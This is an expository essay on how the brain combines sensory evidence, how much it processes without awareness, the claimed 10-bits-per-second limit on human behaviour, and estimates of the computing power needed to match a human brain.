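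To tell white paper from grey, the brain has to allow for the lighting. In 1995 the American vision scientist Edward Adelson drew a checkerboard with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are exactly the same grey on the page, but almost everyone sees the one in the shadow as much lighter, which it would be on a real checkerboard.

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave the classic account of perception as "unconscious inference" in the 1860s. He held that perceptions are conclusions, drawn without noticing, about what would normally cause the present sensations. If you press the outer corner of a closed eye, you see a glow near your nose, because light that reaches that part of the retina normally comes from the direction of the nose. You still see the glow there even when you know that your finger is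 causing it.

The modern version uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a scene, given an image, is proportional to how likely the scene was beforehand multiplied by how likely it is to produce that image. Suppose white and dark grey paper are equally common, but dim light is nine times as common as bright light. White paper in dim light and grey paper in bright light are equally likely to produce the 80 units, so white paper in dim light is nine times as probable.

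### Combining sight and touch

The same approach gives a rule for combining two senses. Suppose a woman both sees and feels a small block. Her visual estimates of its height have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 mm, and her estimates by touch have one of 2 mm. If the errors are independent and neither sense is biased, the most precise combination weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its error:

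weight of vision = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 1/1.25 = 0.8
weight of touch = (1/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2
combined error = √(1/1.25) = 0.89 mm

If vision indicates 55 mm and touch 58 mm, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 58 = 55.6 mm. Its error, about 0.9 mm, is smaller than that of either sense alone. A plain average would have an error of 1.12 mm, so ignoring touch would be more accurate than giving it equal weight.

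Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this rule in 2002. Volunteers judged which of two ridges was taller. They saw each ridge on a three-dimensional display and felt it through devices that pushed back against a finger and thumb, so the researchers could make the two senses disagree by a few millimetres. The researchers first measured how precise each sense was alone, then used the rule to predict people's judgments with both. When the picture was clear, the volunteers relied mostly on vision. As the researchers added noise to it, the volunteers relied more on touch, about as much as the rule predicted. Their judgments also varied less when they used both senses than when they used one, again by about the predicted amount.

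This is strong evidence because the researchers fixed the weights before seeing the results they were predicting. But people don't always combine information so well. Monica Gori and colleagues found in 2008 that children under about eight let one sense dominate instead of weighting both senses by reliability. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) collected many perceptual tasks in which adults fall well short of the best possible performance.

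People can also lose access to the separate estimates that the brain combines. James Hillis, working with Ernst, Banks and Michael Landy, studied two visual cues to a surface's slant: its texture and the difference between the two eyes' images. When they changed the cues in opposite directions so that the weighted average stayed roughly the same, people had trouble noticing any change, although they would have noticed either change alone. People did much better when the conflicting cues came from sight and touch.

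### What a good fit leaves open

A Bayesian model can predict people's judgments without describing what their neurons do. The British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and from the physical parts that carry it out. Ernst and Banks's result concerns the problem. It shows that people's answers are close to the rule's, but more than one procedure could produce such answers.

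In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed a way for neurons to combine signals without calculating weights. Neurons fire more spikes in response to a clear signal than to a faint one. In a simplified version of the idea, each spike counts as one estimate of height, equal to the height that makes its neuron fire most. If vision contributes 80 spikes with an average estimate of 55 mm and touch contributes 20 with an average of 58 mm, the average of all 100 is 55.6 mm. This matches the rule's answer, but no neuron has represented vision's weight of 0.8 or divided by an error. A brain could also approximate the rule with something like a table, by learning from experience which answer to give for each combination of signals.

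The choice between the formula and the spike-counting version affects estimates of computing power. Once the weights are known, the formula takes two multiplications and one addition, or 3 FLOP. The spike-counting version involves 100 spikes, each of which might reach thousands of synapses. The experiment can't show which version is closer to the brain's actual work.

A flexible model can also fit too easily, because a researcher can often find prior beliefs that would make people's biased judgments rational. Ernst and Banks guarded against this by measuring each sense separately, but many perceptual models have no independent check.

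### Responding to what one doesn't report seeing

In a 1986 experiment by Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc, volunteers reached for a light that sometimes jumped while their eyes were moving towards it. They didn't notice the jump, yet their hands corrected course and reached the new position. Their brains had used information about the light's position that the volunteers could not report.

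Blindsight is a more dramatic case. An operation had removed part of a patient's primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. The patient, known as D.B., said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported that, when asked to guess, he could point to lights there and tell horizontal lines from vertical ones far better than chance. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. Another patient, T.N., had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides, and in 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting the obstacles.

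In 1983, John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith raised objections that researchers still debate. Light might scatter from the blind area into the healthy part of the field, some of the damaged cortex might still work, or patients might see faintly but be reluctant to call it seeing. Scatter can't explain all of D.B.'s results, because he couldn't detect a light on his natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, even though that light would have scattered just as much.

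Reluctance to report seeing something is harder to rule out. Suppose a faint light raises an internal signal by one standard deviation, and a cautious person says "I saw it" only when the signal is 2.5 standard deviations above its average without the light. She will report the light about 7% of the time. If she instead has to choose which of two moments contained the light, and picks the one with the stronger signal, she will be right 76% of the time. The same signal produces both results, though her correct guesses could be mistaken for unconscious vision.

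Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this explanation in 1997 with a third patient, G.Y. Caution alone would not explain how his sensitivity differed between reporting and choosing, and healthy people looking at faint stimuli did not show the same difference. But in 2021 the philosopher Ian Phillips argued that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. On either view, the patients' own descriptions badly understated what their visual systems could do.

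Researchers also study healthy people by masking, which means showing a picture or word very briefly and then showing another image that hides it. Dirk Vorberg and colleagues (2003) used masking to hide small arrows. The hidden arrow sped up people's responses to a later arrow pointing the same way and slowed responses to one pointing the opposite way. Changing the timing could increase this effect without making the hidden arrow easier to identify. This is good evidence that the brain can process simple shapes and prepare a movement in response without awareness.

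Claims about more complex processing have fared worse. Liad Mudrik and colleagues reported in 2011 that people become aware of strange scenes, such as someone putting a chessboard in an oven, sooner than ordinary ones, which would mean that the brain had understood the scenes before they became visible. Pieter Moors and colleagues could not replicate this in 2016. In 2018, Natalie Biderman and Mudrik used masks to hide the same kind of scene and found no convincing sign of the effect when people were truly unaware. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues also failed to replicate a 2012 report that people can read phrases unconsciously.

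Selecting participants after the fact can create a false effect, as David Shanks pointed out in 2017. Suppose 100 people can each identify a masked word 60% of the time, and each takes a 40-question test with two choices per question. About 13 of them will score 50% or less by chance. If a researcher keeps only those 13 as "unaware", any effect of the word on their later responses will look unconscious, even though they can see the word some of the time.

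### Moravec's paradox

If people are unaware of much of the work of seeing, how easy seeing feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to build into a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this point in 1988, and it became known as Moravec's paradox. Programmers had found it fairly easy to get computers to play draughts or solve intelligence-test problems at an adult level, but they couldn't give a robot the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

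Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these abilities. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so he thought it might feel difficult because people are bad at it, not because it takes much computation. He also used the retina to estimate the computing power of the whole brain.

Progress in machine vision has since weakened the paradox. In 2012, an artificial neural network called AlexNet learnt to sort photographs into 1,000 categories far more accurately than earlier programs. By 2015, networks made fewer errors on that test than the commonly cited human error rate of about 5%. That baseline was weak because it came mostly from one researcher who had practised on the categories, many of which were dog breeds. Still, people recognise objects in photographs effortlessly, and programmers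 had failed for decades to reproduce that kind of skill.

Language models fit the paradox better. GPT-5, for example, scored much higher in mathematics than in visual processing on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, though this gap may be different in newer models.

Robots have had mixed results. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. That year the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it often made mistakes that a person would not.

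A shortage of data may explain as much of this pattern as evolution does. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens of text used to train the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention. Robotics has no comparable record of hands gripping and moving things, as the roboticist Ken Goldberg argued in 2025. On this view, machines learned language before housework because people had already written so much down. Moravec was right that effort is a bad measure of computation, but his paradox predicts less reliably which skills engineers will build next.

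### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, compares how much information enters the eye with how much people use in their behaviour. Its much-discussed estimate seems to suggest that the brain does very little for its size.

They begin with the cones, the cells that provide nearly all vision in good light. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with noise of about 1 millivolt, so it can take roughly 100 distinguishable levels, or 6.6 bits. It can change about 20 times a second in the engineer's sense of a 20-hertz bandwidth, which allows 40 independent values per second:

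one cone: 40 × 6.6 ≈ 270 bits per second
6 million cones: 6,000,000 × 270 ≈ 1.6 gigabits per second

About a million axons carry signals from each eye to the brain. Strong stimuli can make them fire at an average of 50 spikes per second, and each spike carries around 2 bits. Each optic nerve can therefore carry at most about 100 megabits per second. This is less than a tenth of what the cones could supply, so the retina must compress the image before sending it to the brain.

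To measure behaviour, Zheng and Meister count the different actions that would have changed the outcome of a task. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute. English text is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit of new information:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on the predictability of English, and their speed drops sharply when they type random characters. Treating 26 letters and a space as equally likely would therefore overstate their rate, giving 4.75 bits per character and nearly 48 bits per second. The figure of 10 bits per second is for expert typists. The New York Times (2024) reports that the average speed in a study of 168,000 volunteers was 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same method.

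Slow fingers might explain the low rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In one, the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 looking at the cube. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements (the paper prints 10^16, apparently a slip), so picking out one takes log₂(4.3 × 10^19) ≈ 65 bits:

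65 bits / 5.5 seconds = 11.8 bits per second

Memory contests give similar rates. The record for binary digits studied for five minutes is 1,467, or 4.9 bits per second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. The pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so the rate was 226/12.74 = 17.7 bits per second. Here are some of the other rates that Zheng and Meister collected:

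| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Naming objects shown for half a second | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

These figures are rough. The Tetris estimate seems to contain a mistake. A piece can land in up to 36 ways, and top players place three or four pieces a second. Choosing among 36 placements takes 5.2 bits, so at 3.5 pieces a second the rate would be about 18 bits per second. Multiplying 36 by 3.5 before taking the logarithm gives the published 7. The estimate is higher for speech (39 bits per second) than for listening (13), mainly because the speech figure does not correct for much of the predictability of language. Zheng and Meister say the true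 rate for speech is lower.

None of this matters much for their main point, because the gap they want to explain is so large. Dividing 1 gigabit by 10 bits gives a ratio of 100 million, which Meister calls "the largest unexplained number in brain science" in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*. The ratio compares what the cones could transmit under ideal conditions with what people actually achieve, and the cones normally transmit much less because real scenes are repetitive. But even if they transmitted only a thousandth of their capacity, the ratio would still be 100,000.

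The brain can't pursue many tasks at once, for reasons nobody knows, and this accounts for some of the difference. Meister told Scientific American that the difference would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each.

### Standing, walking and unconscious control

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, which Cook cites as an example of resistance to the claim.

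Control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems on course, offers a way to check the objection. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) discusses how slowly information can be fed back before control fails, and mentions walking as a case scientists had begun to study. For an unstable system, the data rate theorem gives the minimum rate. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) extends the idea to systems that would not go out of control on their own, for which the theorem gives no useful limit.

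A standing person is unstable. If she is treated as a weight balanced one metre above her ankles, a small lean grows at a rate of √(9.8/1) = 3.1 per second, so it doubles about every 0.22 seconds. Any uncertainty about the lean doubles as well, and each doubling takes one new bit to cancel:

1 bit / 0.22 seconds ≈ 4.5 bits per second

A person balancing on one leg can also fall sideways, so balancing requires at least about 9 bits per second in total. Stiff ankles lower this minimum, while a real nervous system with noisy senses will use more. Typing on one leg would therefore take nearly twice the information that typing alone needs, even with ideal balance. This supports Sauerbrei's claim that the total exceeds 10 bits per second but does not show that it is vastly higher.

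Paradromics, which makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in the question, gives a larger estimate. If each of 14 groups of joints can take 10 positions and changes 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes 14 × 3.32 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second. This assumes any joint can move to any position at each moment, but a knee's position depends on where it was a tenth of a second earlier and on what the hip is doing. If posture were as predictable as English, which carries about 1 bit per character instead of the 4.75 it would carry if every character were equally likely, the figure would fall to about 98 bits per second.

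The main disagreement is over what to count. Lam and Zénon (2021) argue in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* that estimates of a fixed human information rate relied too much on simple choices, such as pressing one of several keys. When people follow a moving target, the brain can encode predictable movements with almost no information, so researchers should count only the movements people can't predict. By that standard, walking on a smooth floor may need much less information per second than stumbling on a kerb.

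Zheng and Meister's method deliberately leaves out most of this. They point out that the information in a movement depends on how finely one measures it, since a scratch recorded to the nearest micron contains more bits than the same scratch recorded to the nearest centimetre. The task determines which differences count. In typing, striking a different key changes the text, but striking a key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 doesn't, so the difference in timing is treated as noise. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, applies the same reasoning to the cube. Turning one face involves placing the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting by touch, but these add nothing to the rate because they all serve a single decision.

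This is a fair reason to leave out the exact force of a keystroke, but a weaker reason to leave out balance. Staying upright is also a task with a clear test of success, and a correction that prevents a fall changes the outcome just as pressing a different key does. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore describes one deliberately chosen task at a time, rather than everything the nervous system controls.

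Zheng and Meister do answer a different objection about unconscious processing: that the eyes might feed a great deal of information into the brain's wiring without the person ever being aware of it. Their example is a set of experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical on either side, a range of 40 degrees out of a possible 180. Their visual cortex reorganised to some extent. If it adapted perfectly, the kittens learnt:

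log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits

The number is so small because the kittens had to learn only one fact about their surroundings. The same statistics hold everywhere in an image, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point. The retina's many millions of neurons fall into only about 100 types, and changing one type changes the processing across the whole visual field. Convolutional networks likewise apply one small set of parameters to every part of an image.

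The calculation is sound for a single shared fact, but it does not establish that all unconscious learning is this limited. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules, each handling a small patch of the scene. If each had to learn its own range of angles, the total would be 20,000 bits instead of 2. Stripes are also about the simplest environment possible, so the experiments can't show how much a kitten learns without awareness in a house full of people, furniture and other cats.

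Zheng and Meister's estimate of lifetime memory depends on this argument. Someone who took in 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They add at most 0.8 gigabytes for everything the genome could specify about the brain. If unconscious learning contributes much more than a few bits, this total is not an upper limit.

The kitten argument concerns how much the brain learns over months from what it sees. Sauerbrei was asking how much it uses from moment to moment to control the body, so the argument does not answer him either.

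### Information passed on and operations performed

Even if exactly right, the figure of 10 bits per second would measure how much information passes from a person's surroundings into her actions, not how many operations her brain performs. A computer does almost no arithmetic when it copies the billions of bits in a film from one disk to another. It can do far more arithmetic to choose a chess move, although a choice among 32 legal moves carries at most 5 bits. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so in three minutes it would have examined 36 billion to choose one move.

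Recognising an object also produces few bits. Zheng and Meister note that AlexNet reduces an image of 1.2 million bits to a choice among 1,000 categories, or about 10 bits. This takes roughly 1.4 billion FLOP. A program that named a category at random would also output about 10 bits but would need only a handful of operations, so nearly all of AlexNet's computation goes into finding the correct category.

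Animals may work in a similar way. Zheng and Meister calculate that a tethered fruit fly turning to follow its moving surroundings produces only 0.62 bits per second of steering. This figure covers one direction of turning and may be too low for a fly in free flight. One neuron in a fly's visual system can carry about 100 times as much information about the same kind of motion. To make its small steering corrections, the fly has to combine many such signals, distinguish its own movement from that of its surroundings, and allow for the delay in its muscles.

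The low rate does make the size of the human prefrontal cortex puzzling. This region, which helps to set goals and make decisions, has about a billion neurons, enough for 5,000 fruit-fly brains. Yet computer models with just 2,000 neurons can reproduce simple decisions like those monkeys make in the laboratory. The Transmitter reports Meister's suggestion that the extra neurons may be needed to switch between sources of information, as when a driver looks from the mirror to the speedometer and needs a different 10 bits from each. Studies that repeat one simple task for hours would not detect such switching. Even if the suggestion is wrong, the puzzle comes from comparing real circuits with models of simple decisions, and the output rate alone is not enough to work out how many neurons a decision needs.

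Before a self-driving car can brake for a cyclist, its computers have to find her among the parked cars and shadows in the camera images. A human driver's brain has to find her too, mostly without the driver's awareness. Zheng and Meister call the debate about whether self-driving cars can match human drivers quaint, because roads are designed for creatures that work at 10 bits per second and computers keep getting faster. Steering and braking do take few bits, but the number of bits doesn't show how many operations it takes to find the cyclist.

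## How many operations per second would match the brain

Researchers estimate the brain's computing power by asking how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can do, if it had the right program. They can't count a driver's operations the way they can count those a self-driving car's computer uses to find a cyclist in a camera image, because neurons don't do arithmetic on stored numbers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates that range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

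Carlsmith (2020) tried to narrow this range in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods: counting the brain's parts, scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate, applying the laws of physics to the brain's energy supply, and comparing how fast brains and computers move information.

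### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting parts. The main calculation multiplies three numbers, shown here with his low and high values:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse
low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rates are low compared with the 100 spikes per second that several older estimates used as the average. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but the brain's energy supply limits the average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings tend to give higher rates, probably because electrodes pick up the most active cells.

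The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike is based on the simplest model of a synapse. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a program can represent its effect by adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for more complex behavior. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, allowed 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning.

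This calculation counts no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, even at 1 FLOP per update. Whether synapses are updated on a schedule or only when a spike arrives can therefore affect the estimate more than the number of synapses does.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron many times between spikes. The cost depends on the model:

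| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | For 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns, every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model of electric currents through the cell membrane, every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

These totals happen to cover the same range as the synapse calculation. Carlsmith suspects that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary and that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

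The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. In artificial networks, working out how to adjust the weights takes about as much computation as running the network, so learning roughly doubles the total. Carlsmith adds nothing for other kinds of signal. Some chemical messengers are slow and rare, and it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of one. The brain's non-neuronal cells, which may also process information, each use only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. These facts don't prove that such signals take little computation to imitate, and Carlsmith admits that he relies mainly on neuroscientists' habit of treating them as secondary.

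### If dendrites compute

All three models in the table leave out the shape of the neuron. Real dendrites can produce small spikes of their own, so a branch may process its inputs before passing them on.

This might add little to the cost. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition costs 1 FLOP, and deciding whether the total is large enough to matter costs 10. Carlsmith compares a neuron that adds everything in one place with one that has ten branches, each making its own decision about 100 inputs:

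one place: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP
ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The branches add only 11% to the computation in this comparison, which counts all 1,000 inputs at every step. At one spike per second per synapse, only about one of the 1,000 synapses receives a spike each millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP under the rule used earlier. If each of 100 branches used just 1 FLOP every millisecond to make a decision, the total computation would rise about a hundredfold.

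In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published evidence that a neuron's behaviour is hard to imitate. They trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed computer simulation of one large cortical neuron. They needed a network of five to eight layers to predict the simulated neuron's spikes to the millisecond. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors respond strongly only when the voltage around them has already risen, so the effect of one signal depends on others nearby.

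Carlsmith worked out the cost from the 2020 preprint, which used seven layers of 128 units. Each layer looks back over 35 time steps:

first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million
other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

Each neuron would need about 9 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

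This total is probably much too high, because it assigns as much computation to each tiny cell of the cerebellum as to a large cortical neuron. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons reduces it to about 3 × 10^20. The network was also larger than necessary. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron using a different design with fewer than 10,000 parameters. If each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, that is 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron and about 3 × 10^17 for the cortex, just above Carlsmith's range.

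Both studies imitated a simulation, so neither can show what a living neuron does with the signals it normally receives. Something can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do a supercomputer's work even though forecasters use supercomputers to predict it.

### How much detail to include

The Swedish researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 what it would take to emulate a brain, that is, to run a working copy of it on a computer. AI Impacts gives their figures for the three levels of detail that participants at their workshop thought most plausible:

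| What the emulation keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Spikes and the synapses they reach | 10^18 |
| Voltages and currents in the parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Chemicals inside the cells | 10^25 |

The computation required rises by a factor of ten million across the rows, although every row describes the same brain. Emulating the random behaviour of individual molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s by their estimate. The top row may be slightly off. Carlsmith notes that it seems inconsistent with the method behind the others, which would give 10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second, or 10^19 FLOP/s.

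Adding detail to an estimate can make it less accurate as well as larger. Carlsmith imagines applying the same method to the V100, a 2017 graphics chip from the American company Nvidia, without knowing how it works. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. At 1 FLOP per transistor per tick, the estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s the chip actually performs. Estimates based on counting synapses could be too high in the same way. In some recordings, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons follows only about ten underlying variables, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity.

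A simple model can also leave out something essential. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Any laptop could run simple models of 302 neurons, so a shortage of FLOP/s was not the main obstacle.

### From the retina to the whole brain

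Moravec avoided the question of detail by asking what a piece of the brain accomplishes. He chose the retina, whose job is fairly well understood. He assumed that it detects edges and movement, and knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. For each of the optic nerve's million fibres he allowed ten detections a second, because people can't tell individual images apart when they arrive faster than that:

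1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain weighs about 1,500 grams and Moravec put the retina at 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000. He rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Each step is open to challenge. Sarpeshkar puts the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, which would reduce Moravec's answer to about 4 × 10^12. Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives 10^12 to 10^13, and scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It adjusts to changes in light, anticipates where a moving object will be, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear.

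Later researchers trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that real retinas send down the optic nerve. Carlsmith used two of these to estimate the cost for a whole human retina:

- Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) modelled salamander retinas. If 2,500 cells share most of the network, it needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per optic nerve fibre, or 10^13 for a million fibres.
- Eleanor Batty and colleagues (2017) modelled primate retinas. Their network needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per fibre, or 10^14 for a million.

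Both retina estimates are at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling them up by the various ratios of brain to retina gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

But predicting every spike is harder than detecting edges and movement, and these networks were not designed to minimise computation. The salamander model uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a program that names the objects in photographs, needs only 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten much larger colour images a second, a task that includes detecting edges. This suggests that the retinal models use far more computation than the retina's job requires, though nobody has shown how much more.

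### What share of the visual cortex names objects

Carlsmith also used EfficientNet-B2 to estimate the whole brain's computing power from the visual cortex. The program sorts images into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. People can recognise roughly ten images a second, so he ran the program at that speed. He then needed to know how much more computation it would take to recognise objects as well as people really do, and what share of the brain's capacity goes into the task.

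His middle estimate multiplies the program's cost by 100, because people know far more categories and cope better with unusual pictures. He assumes that naming objects uses 1% of the visual cortex, which he puts at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Object naming would then use between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

10^10 × 100 / 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s
10^10 × 100 / 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s

With other guesses, he gets anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and the 1% is the worst of them. Finding the true share would require listing everything the visual cortex does and measuring how much of the cortex each task uses. But most of its work is unconscious, so people can't report what the tasks are, and experiments keep finding new ones. In mice, the primary visual cortex responds to the animal's movements, and its response to the same picture changes with where the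 mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. In monkeys, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in activity for only about half of the 307 neurons tested. The unexplained variation may be noise or work that researchers haven't identified.

Carlsmith wonders whether the share is a meaningful quantity, and compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The answer also depends on which visual task is chosen. People locate objects as well as name them, and EfficientDet-D7, a program that does both, needs about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, which only names them.

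A newer version of the same calculation uses language models. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that people converse at about 200 words a minute and that a word is about two tokens, or 6.7 tokens a second. The model would need 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. If language used 1% of the brain, the share Eric Drexler assumed for translation in 2019, the whole brain would be equivalent to about 10^15 FLOP/s. The 1% is as much a guess here as it is for vision, and models that write out long reasoning before they answer use far more computation per word delivered.

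### What 20 watts allows

The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the memory researcher Thomas Landauer) showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A circuit that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the answer has lost information, because 5 could also have come from 1 and 4. Landauer's principle says that each lost bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

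1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit
20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

The brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, however it works. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8. An ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore perform about 10^21 such operations per second. Current multiplier circuits erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 per second.

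This limit applies directly to erasing information and only indirectly to computing. A circuit can often avoid losing information by keeping one of its inputs along with the answer. For example, factoring a large number into two primes can take a computer years, but it need not lose any information, because multiplying the primes gives the number back. So a brain could in principle do work that would take an ordinary computer more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

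Real brains are very unlikely to be this efficient. One spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, which is enough energy to erase nearly 10^11 bits. The whole brain's power supply is about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per second. Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules to do work worth one FLOP, which would put the limit at 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds such arguments from the brain's machinery more convincing than the principle itself, but because they are about biology, they lack the certainty of a physical law.

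### Comparing communication

A computer's processors have to wait when data doesn't reach them in time, so the speed at which the brain moves information may indicate how much it computes. Christiano roughly estimated that neurons send 10^11 bytes per second to other neurons nearby and 10^9 across the brain. A V100 GPU moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the brain communicates no better than a V100, it might also compute no faster than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

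AI Impacts gets a higher figure by treating the brain as a network and counting each signal at a synapse as one step along a link. Eight top supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP per step. At the same ratio, the brain would need about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers chose to build those eight machines, and the brain need not share it. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate closely and gives them little weight.

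### Enough to match the brain

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do any mental task as well as a human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgment, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low numbers. Later work on single neurons doesn't clearly change these estimates. Beniaguev's published result supports higher figures, but Spieler's smaller model considerably weakens the case for them.

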